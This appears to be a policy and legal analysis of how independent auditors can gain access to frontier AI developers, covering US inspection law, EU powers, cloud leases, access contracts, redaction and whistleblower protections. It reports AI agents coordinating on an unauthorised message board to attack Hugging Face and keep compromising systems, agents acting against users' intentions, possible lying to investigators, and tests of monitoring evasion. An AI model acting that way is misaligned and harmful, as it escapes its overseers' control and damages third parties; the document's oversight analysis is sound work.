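If Congress or a state gave officials the power to enter AI companies, that power would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applies the amendment to business premises as well as homes. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector tried to enter the working area of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business without a warrant, as the statute allowed. The owner refused, and the Court held that the agency needed a warrant.

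The warrant the Court had in mind is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria, and it doesn't need evidence that the business has broken a rule. It can also apply without telling the business, so the inspection can still be a surprise. This would suit data centres, because an agency could list every site above a certain power draw and choose among them at random.

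New York v. Burger (1987) allows warrantless inspections in what the Court calls closely regulated industries. Police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that the owner of such a business has little expectation of privacy from inspectors. It set three conditions:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
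2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest.
3. The statute must tell owners to expect inspections, and limit their time, place and scope, well enough to stand in for a warrant.

In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months, and hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. The justices added that officers who suspect tampering can guard the register until the hearing. An AI inspector could similarly ask for power to seal a rack of servers while a judge considers the host's objection.

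### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

In Patel, the Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Hotels didn't qualify even though they need licences and must follow hygiene rules. The majority said that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

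AI developers have a harder time making that argument. The laws in New York and Illinois concern models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is far more harm than a junkyard is likely to cause. The newness of AI regulation also doesn't matter much. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court said that if age were the only criterion, a new industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to them, however dangerous it was.

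Frontier AI developers are still lightly regulated, which weakens the case. A mine operator must follow detailed federal safety standards and expect government inspectors several times a year, whereas a frontier developer mostly has to write, publish and follow its own framework, and report incidents. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from 2027, but this is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence to run a dangerous one.

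Burger's second condition, that warrantless inspections be necessary, is also a problem. An operator can delete data or move a model in minutes, which is a good reason for surprise inspections. But an agency can also surprise the operator by getting a warrant in secret, so it would have to explain why even that was too slow.

Courts would therefore probably not treat AI development as closely regulated today. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the argument that it is, because large developers would need a current filing to train models and would face yearly audits and possible emergency orders. But the Act would still fail the third condition, because its audit provisions don't specify who may enter which buildings, or when. Legislators who want inspectors in data centres would do better to write a warrant procedure into the law. This would be a small burden on inspectors and would make the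 power of entry much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

Consent avoids the problem altogether, which is one advantage of entry by contract. The US government could also obtain consent by making inspection a term of its purchases from AI companies.

### Whether a private auditor counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't normally apply to a private auditor hired by a company. This is less clear when a law requires the company to hire the auditor. In Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), the Supreme Court held that regulation alone doesn't turn a private business's decisions into government acts. The government is normally responsible only if it coerced or strongly encouraged the decision.

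Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) is closer to the situation of an AI auditor. Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after some accidents and permitted tests in other situations. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them, and arranged to share the results.

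An Illinois auditor is probably still a private party under these cases, because the company picks the auditor and receives the report, while state officials get only a redacted copy. A federal IVO under the U.S. House of Representatives bill looks more like the testers in Skinner. The government would license it, compel the company to admit it, receive its reports directly and be able to order extra assessments. A court could reasonably treat its demands for access as the government's, at least when officials had ordered the assessment.

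This would give companies the protections in Barlow's and Patel without making the audits unlawful. The bill already provides some of that protection, because the Attorney General has to sue to collect a fine and the company can defend itself. But fines of up to $1 million a day could build up while the company waits for a ruling, and its lawyers could argue that this makes refusal too expensive to be a real choice. A quick hearing before any fines accrue would probably resolve this objection.

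### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this, so a third-party auditor could get legal access even if the company didn't choose them. Article 92 covers access to the model but not entry to the company's premises. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology that financial firms depend on, do allow regulators to enter premises.

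| Provision | Who may use it | What they can reach | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | The model, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| DSA, Article 69 | Commission officials, with auditors or experts to help them | Premises, records, IT systems and algorithms | 1% of annual turnover |
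| DORA, Article 39 | The EU financial authority that oversees the supplier | Any business premises of a critical technology supplier | 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months |
| DORA, Article 30 | The financial firm, an auditor it appoints, and its regulator | The supplier's premises and relevant documents, under contract | None in the article |

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

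Article 75 of the same Act may also provide a right of entry. As adopted in 2024, it applies when one company makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these products, the AI Office gets the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether toys and machines are safe. Under the EU's general product rules, such authorities can enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. Article 75 covers the product's compliance, though, and doesn't give a general right to inspect how the company trains its models. The Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so the current text may differ.

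The EU's Digital Services Act explicitly allows Commission officials to enter a company's premises, seal rooms and records, and ask staff to explain the algorithms. If the company resists, the member state must help, with police if necessary. National law may require a judge to approve this help, but the judge can check only that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force isn't arbitrary or excessive.

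Article 69 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which allows officials to inspect premises, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million. If it were designated a very large search engine, officials could inspect OpenAI's premises, but only to investigate compliance with the DSA. They could ask how the service handles illegal content or risks to elections, but could not count chips to verify a limit on training.

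DORA already allows inspections of the kind of building where AI models run. In November 2025, EU financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The authority responsible for each supplier can enter the supplier's premises and seal them during an inspection. It normally gives reasonable notice, but doesn't have to in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

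An AI auditor can't use DORA's inspection powers, because a DORA inspection has to concern services to financial firms. Outside the EU, the inspecting authority also needs the supplier's consent, and the local authorities must not have objected. Still, DORA undermines the argument that cloud data centres are too sensitive, or too crowded with other customers' equipment, for outsiders to enter.

### When the developer rents its computers

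Suppose a developer in San Francisco trains its models on 20,000 chips in Texas. A cloud company owns the chips and leases the data hall from a property company. The developer hires an auditor to confirm how many chips it uses and signs a contract promising "full access". When the auditor arrives in Texas, the guard at the gate has not been told to expect them.

The developer hasn't necessarily lied, but its contract with the auditor doesn't bind the cloud company or the landlord. To get the auditor to the servers, several agreements have to fit together:

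| Agreement between | What it has to provide |
|---|---|
| Auditor and developer | Names the sites and obliges the developer to obtain entry to them |
| Developer and cloud company | Lets the developer send an outside auditor, and makes the cloud company identify the servers that the developer uses |
| Cloud company and landlord | Lets the cloud company admit its customers' auditors, at short notice if the audit needs it |
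| Cloud company and its other customers | Does not bar outsiders from corridors or halls that the auditor must use |
| Auditor and cloud company | Settles safety rules, confidentiality and liability, and gives the auditor a direct right of entry |

The second agreement is probably the hardest to get. Cloud companies generally prefer to give customers a report from the cloud company's own auditor, which may show that the building is secure but not what a particular customer is doing in it. The duty to identify servers also matters because cloud software can move work between machines, so the developer may not know where its models are running. This matters less for large training runs, which tend to use a dedicated block of chips.

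With the last agreement, the auditor could finish a count already under way even if the developer ended the audit. Otherwise, the auditor enters the data centre only as the developer's guest and loses access as soon as the audit is ended. The cloud company may well refuse these terms, since accepting them would risk offending a customer worth billions.

In the United States, the Illinois audit law and the federal bill both place their duties on the developer, so a cloud company that only rents out chips has no duty under either to let the auditor in. If the developer owns its data centre, fewer parties have to agree to the auditor's entry. Two companies subject to the same audit law could therefore be open to inspection to very different degrees.

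An official with a warrant wouldn't need the chain of contracts, because a warrant can authorise entry to a place regardless of who owns it. But a statute would first have to authorise the inspection. The warrant should cover the tenant's space as well as the building, since a landlord usually can't consent to a search of rooms that a tenant controls.

Another solution is to require access rights in contracts, as Article 30 of DORA does for financial firms and their technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier on site, and no other contract may impede that right. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. For these services, a firm can't lawfully use a supplier that refuses the terms.

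A law for AI could forbid frontier developers to train on rented chips unless the lease lets their auditors into the data centre. It would regulate only the developers, but cloud companies would have a strong reason to agree to the clause. Until such a law exists, a developer that expects audits should ask for the clause before it signs the lease, because it will have much less bargaining power once it has moved thousands of chips' worth of work into the building. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already accept similar terms for European banks, so they could not easily claim that the clause is impossible.

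## Agreeing what auditors may see and publish

Where no law gives auditors a right of entry, they can see and publish only what their agreement with the host allows. The agreement that let six METR employees into Anthropic's offices in October 2026 is probably the most permissive so far. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, announced a month later, are narrower. Both companies had previously let outsiders in for shorter periods, and the reports from that work show which clauses cause problems.

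### People and equipment

Hosts want a say in who audits them. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. A company has good reason to turn away someone who is about to join a rival, but an unlimited right of approval would also let it turn away someone who had criticised it. As a compromise, the contract could list the grounds on which the host may object and give it a week to do so.

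The team also has to be big enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell gave no figures, but the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports the point. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one AI agent did and how it reasoned. Many were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) long.

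The team had three people for six days. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 16,000 days to read all the transcripts.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Hjalmar Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

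An access agreement should therefore say how much computing power auditors get and which models they can use for analysis. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also had to switch off filters against hacking requests because the filters had been blocking the work. Auditors could ask to use another developer's model as a check, though the host may not want its transcripts to reach a rival. Running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the host's machines would avoid this.

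Anthropic gives the METR team work laptops, which let them use internal tools and make it harder to take secrets out of the company. OpenAI was stricter when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test its monitoring of AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. Both researchers used company devices that never left the premises and were escorted on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

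Such rules are defensible because an auditor's network may be less secure than the host's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But a company can usually read what is on its own laptops, and auditors who lose access also lose their notes. The agreement can forbid the host from opening the auditors' files and allow the auditors to leave an encrypted copy with a third party.

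Companies also worry about auditors who work for their rivals. Reuters reported in The Indian Express that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would limit the choice of auditors, because few organisations have the skills and one of them, METR, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

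METR instead limits what its own staff know. Its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR designed the policy mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, so it protects less against deliberate leaks. A company that wants more protection could ask METR to assign different staff to each lab.

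### Systems and data

A company can give auditors the same access as an internal team or list what each auditor may see. According to CNA, Anthropic gives METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI decides what each assessor needs for a particular project. Apollo Research, for instance, gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of behaviour that the monitoring systems flagged. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

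A list of the records auditors may see suits a narrow question, such as whether models try to subvert their own safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses that question, and Apollo will look for such behaviour in training, in tests and in internal use. With a list, the host knows exactly what it is exposing and the auditor has a clear task, but auditors can't ask for records they don't know exist. If they instead get the same access as an employee in a particular job, such as a member of the risk team, they can follow a lead without another negotiation. They can also easily check whether the host is keeping its word, because they should be able to open any file that employee can.

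thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and the work they will do, but argues that their access falls short of an employee's, which is what Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI has more or less conceded the point. A footnote to its announcement acknowledged that METR's work there would be less extensive than METR had proposed, Mother Jones noted.

METR proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this. At OpenAI, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to ITPro. Goodfire's role is partly that of a consultant, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish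 what it finds.

Auditors need to know who selected the data they see, whatever access the contract promises. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request datasets. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 on the third visit, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators used the larger set to correct some mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

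They also tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors can use this method wherever two separate records of the same events exist, so the agreement should give them access to both.

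The scope clause can limit an investigation even when the data is good. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model, which the company said it had deactivated and encrypted. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six resembling ones METR had suggested and a seventh, added by OpenAI, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That was a fair question, though a "yes" would move some of the blame away from the model.

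The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and anything outside the period from 26 June to 13 July. However, OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Auditors probably can't negotiate a right to investigate everything, but they can ask for a procedure for adding questions as evidence emerges and for the right to publish the questions they were unable to pursue. Wijk and colleagues published theirs, so readers can see how much the report leaves open.

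### Interviews with staff

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to.

Interviews can give auditors explanations that a transcript doesn't contain. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One mentioned that agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate with one another, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the message board. The investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope, but they could report it.

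Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This has some merit, because engineers misremember things or describe a system that has since changed, and an attestation gives the public a statement for which the company is responsible. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

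However, an auditor who asks for an attestation reveals to the company what somebody said and, in a small team, may also reveal who said it. The auditor should first look for the same fact in the records. They can also send several requests together, so that no single request points to a particular interview. The law on secrecy and dismissal largely determines how much an employee risks by talking, but the contract can reduce the risk by letting the auditor choose whom to interview from a full staff list, keeping managers and company lawyers out of the room, and forbidding the company to ask afterwards what was said.

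### What stays off limits

At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Each exclusion has a good reason, but it could also keep METR from finding something important.

Customers never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But if a model helped a customer do something dangerous, the evidence may be in that customer's data. An auditor could ask the company for counts and summaries of incidents, or for records with the names removed.

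Legal privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. If a company has its lawyers commission an investigation of an incident, it may be able to claim privilege over the resulting report and so withhold the most useful document from the auditors. The agreement can preserve the auditors' access to the underlying logs and test results, even if a lawyer has asked for a report on them.

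The model's architecture is the hardest case. Its details are valuable to competitors, and auditors can do most tests without them. But the architecture can affect whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answers, which matters a great deal to an auditor who relies on that reasoning. The company could answer a few agreed questions about the design in writing, such as whether the model can carry out long chains of reasoning that never appear as text.

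OpenAI's exclusions for Apollo are reasons for withholding information, whereas Anthropic's are kinds of information. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". An outsider can usually tell whether a document contains customer data, but almost anything inside an AI company might be a security risk or intellectual property. If a host insists on such broad terms, it should have to record each refusal and why it refused, so that the auditor can tell readers how often this happened.

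### Who controls publication

The companies' negotiating positions did not at first match their public promises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI that assessors should have editorial independence. Yet two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

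Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both could be telling the truth, because a company can leave the wording to evaluators and still remove evidence from an evaluator's report.

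More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

Anthropic has since divided its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

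SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, but the two had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

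The company starts evaluators in a lower tier on the grounds that newcomers need time to learn how its models work. They may well make mistakes, but the company can catch those by commenting on a draft. If its approval is also required, it can block a correct finding. A better rule would give the company a fixed period to comment on a new evaluator's draft, then let the evaluator publish whether or not the company likes the result.

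Even a company's comments can soften a report. Wijk and colleagues edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, but explain in a footnote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. Such admissions are rare, but Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters, saying that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. Auditors could publish the company's comments with the report so that readers could judge their effect.

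METR has shown that it can publish an unwelcome verdict. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to show much about the overall level of risk. METR did this work before it had desks at Anthropic.

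An auditor can judge a company's argument without working on site. On-site access should help more with finding evidence that the company left out. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, so readers got METR's conclusions but little of the most informative evidence behind them.

Auditors can write a private report for the company and a separate one for the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself. The public version documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted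 against their users' intentions.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring also produced two reports, but they differed much more in detail. OpenAI got 61 pages, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The contract should require the public version to include at least the methods, the conclusions and how confident the auditors are in each conclusion.

The agreement should also include a deadline for publication. METR has asked for timely publication, and OpenAI has a protocol on publication and "responsible disclosure periods". These periods give a company time to fix a security hole before attackers can read about it. Security researchers often allow software makers 90 days. A similar limit would work here, as long as the report comes out on the agreed date even if the company hasn't finished the repair.

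### Redactions

Some redactions are unavoidable, because a report that explained exactly how to evade a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do it. But companies may also regard the information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk as crucial intellectual property, a person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters. Agreements differ in how much the host can remove and how much the auditor can tell readers about what was removed.

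| Work | What the company can remove | What the auditor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report pilot | Non-public evidence it has not approved | Whether anything important to the conclusions is missing |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms | Descriptions agreed with OpenAI, and whether anything else important is missing |
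| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories | The nature of each redaction, and whether METR thinks it justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

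The right to describe redactions is very valuable and does the host little harm. Readers who see a sentence such as "Anthropic removed two figures on training, and we think readers need them" learn that the conclusion rests on something they can't check, and the sentence gives rivals almost no information. METR and Redwood gave up this right for the monitoring review and said they expected more transparency in future.

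Other auditors could also copy METR's habits of stating at the top of a report whether important information is missing, and of judging the redactions in a company's own documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them.

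For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the other quotations in curly brackets. This kept much of the meaning and showed readers which words were the agents' own.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how two rivals train their models knows something that either would pay for. That risk justifies company laptops, limits on working for competitors and the removal of specific technical details, but not a veto over conclusions. It also doesn't justify letting a company choose the interviewees, since the employees it picks may know just as many secrets as those the auditor would pick.

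When the company and the auditor can't agree on a redaction, someone else has to decide. OpenAI's protocols include one on oversight and dispute resolution. A good procedure would name a person both sides trust, let that person read the passage in full, and require a decision within days. If the company wins, the auditor should still be able to say they objected.

### Length of stay and leaving

OpenAI originally planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. It invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out problems with the data, and they received the most complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but it had no obligation to do so. If it had stopped at two days, the researchers would have had to publish with a fraction of the transcripts.

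An agreement can make the end of an investigation depend on the work as well as on a set date. For example, the auditor might get a fixed period that starts only when the host has delivered the agreed data, with a right to return if the data turns out to be incomplete. For an embedded team with broader duties, a long term with automatic renewal is better, because a company that decides every few months whether to renew can hint that a friendlier report would help the team's chances.

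Auditors also need to return after the audit to check that the problems they found have been fixed. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. Retesting a known weakness is usually much quicker than finding it, so a few days' access a month or two later may be enough.

After they leave, auditors will have to go on protecting secrets, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. Auditors should also still have the right to publish what they found while they had access, keep enough notes to defend it, and correct the company if it misdescribes their work.

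The exit clause matters most when the host ends the arrangement early. Hosts of voluntary checks can decline the next one. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Other refusals might go unreported. In a joint exercise such as the Frontier Risk Report, a company that could drop out unannounced before publication could avoid a bad result, and readers would see only the companies that had stayed.

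In its October proposal, METR asks for openness about limits on access, and the most serious limit is the end of access. The contract should therefore let the auditor announce that the work has stopped, and say when it stopped, who asked for it to stop and which questions remained unanswered. Neither side has anything to hide before the work starts, so they can agree on the wording of the notice then.

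## Legal protections and duties of auditors

A contract binds only the host and the auditor. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or someone harmed by a model from suing the auditor who called it safe. A private auditor lacks the immunities that treaties give to international inspectors and the special protection that federal law gives many officials against assault. Legislators wrote most of the other relevant laws with employees, accountants or hackers in mind, and whether such a law covers an embedded auditor often depends on how it defines a single term.

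### Removal and retaliation

No general rule of American law stops an AI company from removing an embedded auditor. METR acknowledged that any company in the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

A listed company can dismiss the accountants who audit its books, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then states, in a letter that investors can read, whether it agrees with the company's version. A similar rule for AI auditors would let a host end the arrangement but require it to do so publicly.

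A host can also punish auditors without removing them. It might complain to their employer, refuse to renew the contract or warn other AI companies against them. Whistleblower laws forbid this sort of retaliation, but mostly by a company against its own staff.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
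| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and some individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, but not people who are genuinely independent of the company | Government agencies, courts, supervisors and board members |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Federal officials, Congress, managers |

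METR's team at Anthropic does not clearly fit any of these definitions. SB 53 protects only a developer's employees, although an early draft also included contractors and unpaid advisers. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so people there have to rely on the Labor Law, which covers individuals a company hires as contractors but probably not people on another organisation's payroll. The Illinois Act excludes people who work free of the company's control, outside its usual business and in an established trade of their own, which fairly describes an outside auditor.

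Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and sue if the department took too long to decide. An auditor working alone for a company would be covered. METR's staff might not be, because Anthropic's contractor is METR, not the six people it sent. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a contractor's employees to the definition of who is covered.

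Two older federal laws go further, but only for certain kinds of wrongdoing. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law protecting people who report fraud at listed companies also covers the employees of those companies' private contractors. That decision protects a METR employee more clearly from retaliation by METR than from retaliation by the host. The False Claims Act protects contractors and agents as well as employees, but only when they report someone cheating the government out of money. An auditor could rely on it after discovering, for example, that a company had lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract.

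### Suits over trade secrets

A host that wants to silence an auditor has an obvious weapon in trade-secret law, because nearly everything an embedded auditor sees is secret. Congress limited this weapon in 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person who discloses a trade secret is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets three conditions:

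1. The person makes it to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
2. The person makes it in confidence.
3. Its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person may also put the secret in a court filing, provided the filing is under seal.

An auditor who discovers that a company sent California a false incident report can give the Attorney General the evidence, including secrets, but has no immunity for giving the same evidence to a newspaper or to another company whose systems are at risk. The immunity also doesn't cover reports of a practice that is dangerous but legal. This is a serious limit in AI, where most binding rules are about publishing plans and reporting incidents.

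The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so a host could still sue for breach of contract. Judges are often reluctant to enforce a secrecy clause against someone who reported a crime, but the auditor would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument. The statute protects an "individual", so it is unclear whether METR, as an organisation, could rely on it. It also expressly doesn't excuse unlawful access, so an auditor can't break into a locked folder to get evidence.

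Even someone with a good defence may not escape a suit quickly. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken its documents and given them to a lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the outset because the court had no evidence yet about what the employee meant to do with the documents.

The statute requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed. An auditor should ask for the notice and for a sentence saying that nothing in the agreement prevents reports to officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, has a separate rule that already forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting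 possible securities violations to it. This rule could help an auditor who finds that a company has misled its investors about safety.

### Computer misuse and safe harbours

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that this didn't violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, a person exceeds their authorised access if they enter files or folders that are off limits to them.

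The ruling mostly helps auditors who have a company login. Reading a file that is open to them for a reason the company dislikes isn't hacking, though it may breach their contract. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put a file off limits or only a technical barrier can. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that the ruling had not fully dispelled independent researchers' fears. It also listed copyright and contract claims among the risks they face.

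An auditor's best protection is written permission that names the systems, the accounts and the kinds of attack allowed. When METR's staff attacked the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, their work would have been a crime without the companies' consent. A company can consent only for systems it has authority over, so an auditor whose test might touch a cloud supplier's equipment also needs the supplier's permission.

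Researchers who work without such permission have asked for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't sue or ban them for testing in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for one in March 2024. It also examined the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Many companies' terms of service forbade the testing that would reveal a dangerous flaw.

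In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges. It also may not cover much AI research, since getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice isn't obviously a test of computer security.

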